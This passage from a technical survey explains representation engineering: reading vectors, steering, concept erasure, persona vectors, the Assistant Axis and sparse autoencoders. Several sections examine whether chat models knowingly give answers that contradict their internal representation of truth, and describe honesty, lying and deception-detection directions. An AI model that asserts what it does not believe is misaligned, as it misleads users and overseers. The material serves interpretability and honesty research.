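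Zou and colleagues give two main reasons for not explaining networks purely through circuits. First, tracing a circuit takes a great deal of manual work, which had limited researchers to narrow abilities such as identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Second, some networks keep working surprisingly well after researchers remove entire layers, which Zou and colleagues consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. The second argument seems too strong, because backup circuits could allow a network to survive the loss of a layer.

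A direction for truthfulness may show what a layer represents, but not how earlier layers computed that representation. Zou and colleagues see a place for both studying representations and tracing how a model computes them, and they hope that research will eventually connect the two approaches.

### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues call their basic method linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. They first put each text into a template. For truthfulness, they ask the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer, give it a question and an answer, and end the template with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The model's assessment would come next, so the activation for the last token should reflect it.

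The researchers save that activation at one layer for every text. They then group the texts, usually into 5 to 128 pairs, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and normalize the differences. The first principal component of the differences is the reading vector, v. To score a new text, they put it in the same template and take the dot product of v and the new activation.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share. If a pair consists of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the difference contains little about the question's topic. Zou and colleagues often pair texts at random, though, which removes much less. If h₁ and h₂ are independent draws from the same set of activations, then for any direction v,

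Var(v · (h₁ − h₂)) = 2 Var(v · h).

Apart from the normalization, random pairing therefore gives the direction along which the activations already varied most. The method then depends on the template to make the concept the largest source of variation. In a test on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a 2023 chat model, accuracy at judging which scenarios were more pleasant was much lower without the template.

The template may also explain part of the method's advantage over CCS. On six datasets with DeBERTa, reading vectors averaged 82% accuracy, compared with 69% for CCS, but only the LAT prompts told the model which property to assess. Even with the template, a few runs on standard question-answering tests did much worse than average. Zou and colleagues attribute this to small samples in which a superficial feature dominated the first component.

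### Concepts and functions

A model can judge correctly that a character in a story is lying without lying itself. Zou and colleagues therefore distinguish concepts, such as truthfulness, from functions, such as lying. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, describe concepts as static properties and functions as dynamic ones. The two need different prompts:

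| | Concept | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Example | How truthful an answer is | Speaking honestly or dishonestly |
| Prompt | Asks how much of the concept a text contains | Tells the model to behave in one of two opposite ways |
| Pair | Two texts in the same template | The same text after opposite instructions |
| Activations | Usually the last token of the prompt | Every token of the response |

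For honesty, the template tells a chat model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, followed by the same statement. Subtracting the model's activations for the dishonest version from those for the honest one gives differences that all point roughly the same way. This is a problem for principal component analysis, which starts by subtracting the average and so removes the direction they share. Suppose the differences are (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1), where the first number tracks honesty. Their average is (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves variation only in the second number.

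Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference, which here gives (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). The average is now zero and the first number varies more than the second, so the first principal component is the honesty direction.

The resulting vector distinguished honest from dishonest instructions on held-out examples with over 90% accuracy. This is weak evidence that it detects lying, because it could have detected the instruction instead. The researchers also tried scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. A made-up claim of self-defense after a killing produced more dishonest readings than a confession to copying homework. But the vector also responded when the model was discussing whether to lie, so it partly tracked the topic of lying.

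### Reading answers to TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues tested the truthfulness concept mainly on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in a version where one of several answers is correct. They compared three ways of choosing an answer. Standard scoring adds up the log probabilities of each answer's tokens and picks the highest total. The prompted heuristic has the model rate an answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "Very low" (−1) to "Very high" (1), then averages the step values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 60% chance of "High" (2/3) and a 40% chance of "Neutral" (0) give a score of 0.4. The third way picks the answer with the highest projection onto the reading vector.

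The reading vectors came from three sets of texts: 50 examples from a science exam dataset (set 1), five examples written by Llama-2-Chat-13B (set 2), and the six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with a true and a false answer (set 3).

| Method | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Llama-2-Chat 13B | Llama-2-Chat 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% | 32.3% |
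| Prompted heuristic | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% | 47.2% |
| Reading vector, set 1 | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% | 56.8% |
| Reading vector, set 2 | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% | 60.6% |
| Reading vector, set 3 | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 60.7% |

Most of the average gain over the heuristic comes from the smallest model. For the 13B model, the vector from the science questions did slightly worse than the heuristic, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over 15 trials.

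The researchers still used labels to choose the layer and the sign, with 25 labeled science questions for set 1 and a handful of examples with known answers for the other two sets. This is far less supervision than a labeled probe needs. The 7B model has 32 layers, so there are 64 combinations of layer and sign. Choosing one takes at most 6 bits of information, whereas a probe on that model fits 4,096 weights.

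The choice of layer still matters a lot. With set 3, the 13B model scored 54.2% at the layer chosen using the six sample questions and 64.2% at the layer that did best on the test. Choosing the wrong sign would be worse, since it would select the answer that looks least truthful. The search for a direction within a layer is therefore unsupervised, but the procedure as a whole is not.

The choice of token also affects accuracy. Zou and colleagues repeated the test with prompts in which the user suggested a random rating. At the last token, accuracy for the 13B model fell from 49.7% to 37.8%, about as large a drop as the heuristic's. At the middle token of "truthfulness" in the closing sentence, it stayed at 50.6%. Accuracy probably fell at the last token because that token also carries the answer the model is about to give, which the user's suggestion affects.

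### Dishonest or ignorant?

Zou and colleagues define a truthful model as one that avoids false statements and an honest model as one that asserts what it believes. They conclude that the models' low scores on standard evaluation are largely due to dishonesty, that is, the models knowingly give answers that differ from their internal concept of truth.

The results are evidence that the model's wrong answers aren't due only to ignorance. A direction found from 50 science exam examples can't have supplied the answers to questions about unrelated misconceptions, so the information must already have been in the activations, at least for the questions where the direction gave the right answer and standard scoring gave a wrong one.

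But this doesn't show that the models were dishonest, because standard scoring measures how probable an answer's wording is, and a familiar misconception can be probable text whether or not the model represents it as true. Adding up log probabilities also favors short answers. Five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a total log probability of about −3.5, while ten tokens with a probability of 0.6 each total about −5.1, so the shorter answer scores higher even though each of its tokens is less probable.

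The heuristic's results are also hard to explain as dishonesty. When the researchers asked the 70B model to rate the answers, its accuracy rose from 29.9% to 59.2%, almost three quarters of the way to the 69.8% reached by the best reading vectors. A model that was hiding its assessment should not have revealed so much of it when asked. The remaining ten points are better evidence of information missing from the output, though a poor rating scale could explain some of them. Asking barely helped the 7B model, and the data can't show whether it withheld its assessment or used the scale badly.

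Zou and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be less honest, because the heuristic's accuracy rose with size while standard accuracy did not. But larger models might instead be better at predicting the misconceptions people write.

### Four tests of a direction

High accuracy is only one of four kinds of evidence that Zou and colleagues recommend collecting about a direction:

| Test | What the researchers do | What success supports |
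|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predict the concept from the projection, including on new kinds of text | The direction carries information about the concept |
| Manipulation | Strengthen or weaken the activation along the direction | The direction affects the model's behavior |
| Termination | Remove the direction and measure the loss in performance | The model needs the direction for the task |
| Recovery | Remove the concept completely, then restore only the direction | The direction is enough for the task |

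A direction can pass one test and fail another. For example, if a model stores a concept in two places, removing one copy may have no effect, even though adding to that copy changes the output. The recovery test is especially demanding because success is weak evidence if the researchers didn't first remove the whole concept.

Zou and colleagues mostly ran correlation and manipulation tests. They used the first three tests to compare several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant a scenario is. Logistic regression predicted utility best but hardly changed the output, while the difference of means did best overall. One would expect this if the best direction for reading a concept is often not the direction that changes it.

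### Risk and other concepts

The method also worked for concepts that have no obvious right answer. Zou and colleagues report accuracies of 81.0% for utility, 85.0% for morality, 72.5% for power, 92.6% for probability and 90.7% for risk. The probability and risk tests involved picking which of two scenarios had more of the concept, so guessing would score 50%. For power, they used labeled rankings to form the pairs. They found that the function template tracked a model's own inclination to seek power better than the concept template did.

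They also tested whether three of these readings fit together. The risk of an action is its expected loss,

risk = Σ p × max(0, −U),

where the sum covers the possible consequences, p is the probability of each and U is its utility. A bet with an 80% chance of a utility of 3 and a 20% chance of −5 has a risk of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.

Vicuna-33B wrote five plausible consequences of each action. The researchers then used reading vectors from Llama-2-Chat-13B to score the probability and utility of each consequence, and applied a softmax to the probability scores. The logarithm of the risk calculated from these scores rose roughly linearly with the score from a separate reading vector for risk, most clearly in the earlier layers.

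Zou and colleagues see this as a sign of coherent internal concepts. A simpler explanation could be that the utility and risk vectors both respond to how unpleasant a text sounds. The two measures of risk would then agree even if the probability readings were useless. Repeating the calculation with equal probabilities for all five consequences would help distinguish these explanations.

To study emotions, the researchers used more than 1,200 short scenarios that did not name the emotion. In the later layers of Llama-2-Chat-13B, the activations formed separate clusters for happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust.

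*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined how such vectors relate to one another by applying principal component analysis to vectors for 171 emotions in a Gemma model. The first component ran from cheerful and kind to terrified and hysterical, and accounted for 26.7% of the variance, close to the roughly 27% in the original study by Sofroniew and colleagues. The second ran from emotions like outrage to calmer ones like serenity. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the replication fixed the signs using emotions selected before any comparison.

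### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the same idea to the characters that chat models can play. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to act as 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. Another model checked which responses played the role. The researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over the tokens of those responses to get a vector for the role. They then subtracted the mean of all the role vectors and computed the principal components.

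The first component had roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and roles such as bard, ghost and trickster at the other. Lu and colleagues interpreted it as similarity to the Assistant, the helpful character that chat models play by default. They reached this interpretation by inspecting the roles at each end, so it needed further checks:

- **Other models.** The roles lined up along the first component in almost the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair.
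- **The default character.** The researchers projected the model's ordinary responses onto each component, on a scale where 0 is the nearer end of the range of roles and 0.5 is the middle. The Assistant was at 0.03 on the first component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the next nine.
- **A direct contrast.** They subtracted the average role vector from the default Assistant's activation and named the result the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model, far higher than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions.
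- **Behavior.** Moving activations along the axis changed how readily the models gave up their Assistant identity.

These checks support the interpretation well, but the choice of data may have contributed to the result. The analysis included separate vectors for responses in which the model played a role while still identifying itself as an AI, which makes it more likely that the vectors will differ mainly in how Assistant-like they are.

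Lu and colleagues also ran the chat model's responses through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which had no chat training. The base model's first component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the chat model's. They conclude that the axis probably comes from the original training on text. But the base model was reading text the chat model had written, so the component may also partly reflect a difference in writing style between a consultant and a bard.

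The first component doesn't always have this meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, it did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others, and the default Assistant was not at one end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the direct contrast, a difference of means between two sides that the researcher specifies in advance. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast to study the Assistant and its personas. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) tests both principal components and differences of means as a basis for detecting deception and sycophancy.

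The meaning of the first component can also change with the choice of characters or traits, because it captures the largest difference within that particular set. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used a different set of personas and found a first component that ran between refusal and frustration. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analyzed 385 trait representations and found a first component that tracked intellectual refinement and competence.

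Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis to monitor simulated conversations. The models stayed close to the Assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In another experiment, the position of a model's first response on the axis had a correlation of 0.39–0.52 with how often it gave harmful answers on the next turn. The axis does not measure harmfulness itself, since the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

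## Steering: changing behavior by changing activations

A reading vector's accuracy can't show whether its direction affects the model's output. Steering tests this by changing the activation while keeping the prompt and weights the same, so any change in the output must come from the change to the activation. Zou and colleagues argue that a reading method is therefore more trustworthy if its directions also work for control.

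### Four operations on an activation

Suppose a direction of length 1, v = (0.6, 0.8), tracks how polite a model's next reply will be. A prompt gives the activation h = (−2, 1), whose projection onto v is −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4. Another prompt gives the activation s = (3, 0), whose projection is 1.8. The table shows four ways to change h:

| Operation | Formula | New activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|
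| Addition | h + v | (−1.4, 1.8) | 0.6 |
| Conditional amplification | h + sign(h · v)v | (−2.6, 0.2) | −1.4 |
| Projecting out | h − (h · v)v | (−1.76, 1.32) | 0 |
| Swapping a component | h + (s · v − h · v)v | (−0.68, 2.76) | 1.8 |

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, including those that are already polite. Conditional amplification pushes each activation further toward the side it is already on, so it makes a slightly rude reply ruder. Multiplying v by a larger number strengthens either effect.

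Projecting out v removes any difference along it, but a projection of zero isn't necessarily neutral. If polite prompts normally have a projection of 5 and rude ones 3, setting both to 0 takes them outside the model's usual range. Setting both to 4 would remove the difference and keep them within that range.

Swapping sets h's projection onto v to the value it has on another real input, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a strength. This method, called an interchange intervention or activation patching, can also copy an entire activation.

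### Erasing a concept

Testing whether a model needs a concept requires removing all of it, which can take more than one projection. *Null It Out* (2020) describes iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the classifier's direction, and repeats this on the result until new classifiers can no longer detect the concept.

The earlier example of gender and capital letters shows why INLP needs several rounds. The activation is h = (c + s, s), where c tracks gender and s tracks capital letters. Let c be 1 or −1 equally often, and let s vary independently with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The readout for c is (1, −1), and projecting it out leaves (s + c/2, s + c/2). This still contains c, so a new classifier can partly recover it. A second projection leaves (0, 0), removing both c and s. A real model has thousands of dimensions,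 so it would lose a much smaller share of its other information, but every round removes some.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) instead projects out the difference of means, only once. In the example, this removes the first number and leaves (0, s). In experiments on gender in word vectors, one projection prevented linear classification about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbors of random words less. But INLP scored better on WEAT, a test for biased word associations.

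*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that linear predictors can't do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. A linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output for the class's average activation, so classes with the same average activation also get the same average output. For any convex loss, such as the logistic loss, replacing every output with that average never increases the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the predictor.

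Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the concept, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this simplifies to

r(h) = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ,

where δ is the difference of means, μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. The fraction measures the concept along the best direction for reading it, and the formula then subtracts that amount along the direction in which the concept moves the activation. In the example, LEACE reads c with (1, −1) and subtracts it along (1, 0):

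| Method | Result | Can a linear classifier detect c? | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (s + c/2, s + c/2) | Yes | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | No | 3 |
| Projecting out the difference of means | (0, s) | No | 2 |
| LEACE | (s, s) | No | 1 |

*MidSteer* (2026) shows that projecting out the difference of means gives the same result as LEACE when the activations average zero and vary equally in every direction.

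Linear erasure leaves other traces of a concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a projection can have the same average for both classes and still have an AUROC above 0.5. Suppose the projection is 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four positive examples and 0 for every negative one. Both classes average 0, but three of the four positive examples rank above the negatives, so the AUROC is 0.75. A nonlinear layer could separate the classes completely by checking whether the projection is zero.

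Because later layers might recover an erased concept in this way, *LEACE* also introduces concept scrubbing, which applies the method at every layer in turn. The paper uses concept scrubbing to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information.

### From a pair of prompts to an adapter

Several steering methods for language models date from 2023. Activation addition, by Turner and colleagues, subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another and adds the difference to the activations at the start of a new prompt. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages the difference over hundreds of contrast pairs, which reduces noise, and adds the result at every token after the user's prompt. Inference-time intervention uses linear probes to find a small set of attention heads whose outputs predict truthfulness, then shifts those outputs.

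Zou and colleagues compared three ways of controlling a model. The simplest adds a reading vector, which is the same for every input. The second adds a contrast vector, calculated separately for each input. They run the model on a question once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully. They then subtract the second activation from the first and add the difference to the model's activations as it processes the question without either instruction.

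Changing an early layer's activations also changes those of later layers, so contrast vectors computed in advance would no longer match them. The researchers therefore compute and apply the vectors one layer at a time. With the additional runs, the method takes more than three times as much computation as ordinary use.

The third approach, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), trains the model to produce the shifted activations by itself. The original weights stay fixed, and training adds a small correction to the attention weights in the form of a product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a correction of rank 8 needs 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The target activation at each chosen layer is

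t(x) = h(x) + α[h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)] + βv,

where h is the activation in the original model, v is an optional reading vector, and α and β set the strengths. Training minimizes

Σ ‖m(h′(x) − t(x))‖,

where h′ is the activation in the adapted model, the sum runs over examples and layers, and m is 0 for tokens before the response and 1 afterward. Once training ends, the researchers can merge the correction into the weights, so using the model costs no more than before.

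Zou and colleagues tested all three on TruthfulQA, using standard scoring by probability. They took their reading vectors and LoRRA training examples from ordinary instructions unrelated to the test:

| Method | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Llama-2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
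| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

Contrast vectors raised accuracy by 17–18 percentage points, while telling the models to be more truthful did not help. Zou and colleagues take the gains as further evidence that the models had been dishonest. However, the questions are about misconceptions, so making a model more skeptical of popular claims could also raise its score. The fixed reading vector raised accuracy by only 3.1 and 6.5 points, so most of the improvement doesn't come from moving every activation along one honesty direction.

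LoRRA also changed behavior over longer interactions. In 30 text-based games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, training the 7B model away from immoral and power-seeking behavior reduced its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0. Its game reward fell only from 19.5 to 19.4.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) applied steering to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about training chat models, explains that their method automatically extracts a vector for a trait from a plain-language description. This persona vector is the mean activation on examples with the trait minus the mean activation on examples without it.

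Researchers can monitor a trait by projecting activations onto its vector. They can also strengthen the trait by adding the vector to the activations, or weaken it by subtracting the vector. Subtraction could help if fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) has accidentally changed the model's character.

The same vectors can help predict such changes. If the responses in a training set project further along a trait's vector than the model's own responses to the same prompts, fine-tuning on them should strengthen the trait. For example, if the average projection is 2 for the model's own responses and 5 for the training set, the difference of 3 would be a warning sign, though only experiments can show how much the trait would change.

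In later work described in the book, researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard model of human personality, and combined traits by adding and subtracting the vectors. Arditi and colleagues, in a study that Yao and colleagues discuss, also tied chat models' refusals to a low-dimensional direction.

### Steering compared with prompting

Most early studies compared steering with no steering, but a user can often change a model's behavior by asking. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 chat models from 2024. Each method that learned from labels had up to 144 examples per concept.

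A judge model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. For each concept and steering method, the researchers chose the steering strength using one set of instructions and measured the score on another.

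| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | Not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. This fits the idea that the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that changes it. High detection scores are also less impressive than they seem, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

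Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both tasks. During training, it measures the concept along the direction, adds the direction back in proportion to the strongest measurements, and adjusts the direction to make the example responses more probable. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on the smaller model but not on the larger one. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger, and no steering method improved nearly as much.

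The benchmark's setup partly explains some of the low scores. Its version of linear artificial tomography paired activations at random and didn't use a template that names the concept, though Zou and colleagues had found such a template important. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of concepts favors specific words over abstract ideas. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all.

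Stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. In earlier layers, steering beyond a certain strength also made the concept itself less apparent. Superposition may explain these effects, because the vector for one concept overlaps slightly with the vectors for many others. Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that combining interventions may cause further side effects, since one can strengthen or cancel another.

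AxBench shows that steering was a poor substitute for prompting on these tasks. This result is less relevant to steering as a scientific test, since researchers may want to know whether a direction has any effect, even if prompting would work better.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can improve behavior on average but have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) looked for such cases by testing contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the target behavior. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations at the two answer tokens.

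The study added the vector to each input's activations at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer. The slope of this difference with respect to strength is the input's steerability. If one input has a slope of 3 and another has a slope of −1, the average is 1, so steering seems to work even though it has the opposite effect on the second input. On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs.

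Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "A", and others when it was "B", although the researchers had balanced the letters when extracting the vectors. "Yes" and "No" caused similar differences. These biases explained much of the variation between inputs on some datasets but left most of it unexplained on others.

The vectors usually still worked, though less well on average, when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This limits their use, because people often want steering to produce behavior that a model doesn't normally show.

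*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is less reliable when the activations for the two behaviors overlap, and when the individual contrast pairs used to build the vector give different directions. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to the steering vector (1, 0), and so do (1, 3) and (1, −3). Each difference in the first set has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with that vector, compared with 0.32 in the second, so the vector represents the second set poorly.

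Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that some of this unpredictability is unavoidable. For a given prompt, let d be the step from the model's current activation to one that expresses the target concept in fluent text. They assume that d is a sum of overlapping concept directions,

d = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₙaₙ.

Each concept's contribution may have a part perpendicular to d, but these parts must cancel, because the total is d itself.

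A steering vector built from many other examples won't point exactly along d. Under the hypothesis, it has a part along d, which is called the axis, and a part in a plane perpendicular to d. The part along the axis moves the output toward the concept. The part in the plane can help or hinder this, depending on its direction. If d is (1, 0), the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) are equally close to it but may have different effects. The hypothesis is named after the resulting cylindrical structure around each prompt's activation, where a point has a position along the axis, a distance from the axis and an angle around it.

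Knowing d isn't enough to determine which angles help. For example, three concept directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another satisfy a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0, so strengths of 1, 0 and 0 give the same d as strengths of 2, 1 and 1. The two mixtures contain different amounts of the competing concepts, so the same steering vector could help with one and not the other. Different mixtures can produce the same d whenever there are more concepts than dimensions.

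Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Reducing the perpendicular part of a steering vector made the concept appear only at higher strengths but kept the output coherent for longer. This matches the hypothesis, but reducing one part also shortens the whole vector, and a shorter vector would probably both express the concept less and disrupt coherence less anyway.

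Prompts with similar values of d did not tend to need similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but noisy ratings from the judge model or nonlinear effects in later layers could also produce it. The theorem covers only predictions based on d and the steering vector, so measuring something else about the prompt might still help predict the steering strength it needs.

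### Does the model normally use the direction?

Even when steering works perfectly, the model might not use that direction on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network that has three hidden units. In a version with simple numbers, an input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The network ignores the first unit, and the second is always 0, so the output normally depends only on the third.

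Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and swaps in the component along (1, 1, 0) from a run on x = 3. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output rises from 1 to 3, the same output as for x = 3. This happens because the swap uses information in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second unit, which never varies on real inputs. The result can make the direction seem to carry the input to the output when it doesn't. The paper recommends separately testing the part of the direction that is connected to the output, and checking how much that part varies across ordinary examples.

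A method that learns a direction from its effect on the output is especially likely to find such shortcuts. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that replacing the activation's component along it with the component from a second input makes the model give the second input's answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) points out that these swaps often change the output more than copying the entire activation from the second input does. For one movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping along a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire activation there.

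Copying part of an activation can change the output more than copying all of it if the remaining part shifts the output in the opposite direction. Suppose the output is the sum of an activation's two numbers, and changing the input adds 3 to the first and −1 to the second. Copying the whole new activation into the original run raises the output by 2, but copying only the first number raises it by 3. The larger effect doesn't mean that the first number represents the concept more purely.

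Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the whole input, the effects just before the output fell close to that target across 14 models. Inside the networks, directions trained with the usual objective also worked at places where copying the entire activation had no significant effect. They recommend reporting the effect of copying the entire activation alongside the effect of any learned direction.

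When researchers choose how strongly to add a steering vector, they have no such natural reference point, so removing the direction is a useful second test. Zou and colleagues compared directions for how pleasant a scenario is. One direction, taken from the difference between two prompts, predicted pleasantness and steered the output well. But removing this direction by projection did not noticeably reduce accuracy, so the model could evidently judge the scenarios without it.

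## Sparse autoencoders: listing features without choosing them first

Probes, reading vectors and steering vectors all start from a concept a researcher has chosen. Even CCS, which uses no labels, looks for a feature that behaves like truth. These methods are therefore unlikely to find a feature that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no contrast pairs or named concept. It learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of activations and combines those directions to rebuild the activations.

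### Encoder, decoder and loss

If a model stores its features in superposition, each activation should be the sum of a few directions from a list that contains more directions than the activation has dimensions. Principal component analysis can't produce this list, because it finds at most as many directions as there are dimensions and makes them all perpendicular.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a standard design with two layers. The encoder calculates a strength for every feature in the dictionary,

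fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where x is the activation, and eᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … ,

where dᵢ is the direction for feature i and c is a constant vector. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that favors using few features. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

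Suppose activations had two numbers and the dictionary had three directions of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1). The activation (2.6, 0.8) equals 2d₁ + d₂, because (2, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). It also equals 2.6d₁ + 0.8d₃. With λ = 0.1 and c = 0, the losses are:

| Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ + d₂ | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2.6d₁ + 0.8d₃ | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
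| 2.6d₁ | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

The first two rows have the same error, but the first has a smaller penalty. An encoder with e₁ = (1, −0.75), e₂ = (0, 1.25), e₃ = (−1, 1) and no constants would produce the first row. The first two strengths are 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and the third is 0 because −2.6 + 0.8 is negative.

The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too small. If one feature has a true strength of 2, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2, or 1.95 when λ = 0.1. Later designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead of penalizing their strengths.

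### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers had learned dictionaries from language models' activations before, but sparse autoencoders became prominent in 2023. Anthropic trained some on a one-layer transformer and found features for Arabic script and DNA sequences, among others. Lee and colleagues report that Huben and colleagues found interpretable features in Pythia-70M, a small open model, including one for words beginning with "w". It wasn't clear at the time whether the method would work on models that people actually used.

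Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of March 2024. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. They called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
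| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text.

The best-known feature, from the largest dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening it steered the model's output toward the bridge, so the feature's direction affected the model's behavior as well as tracking a topic.

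### Labeling a feature and testing the label

An autoencoder produces numbered directions without names. To name one, researchers read the texts on which it is most active. One of the Claude features was strongly active on text about trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, so Templeton and colleagues called it "transit infrastructure".

A feature's label may fit its strongest activations better than its weaker ones. To check this for four features, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each feature against its label, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that the label cleanly identified. The strongest activations all fit well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also activated more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret,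 so the ratings don't show how well labels fit a typical feature.

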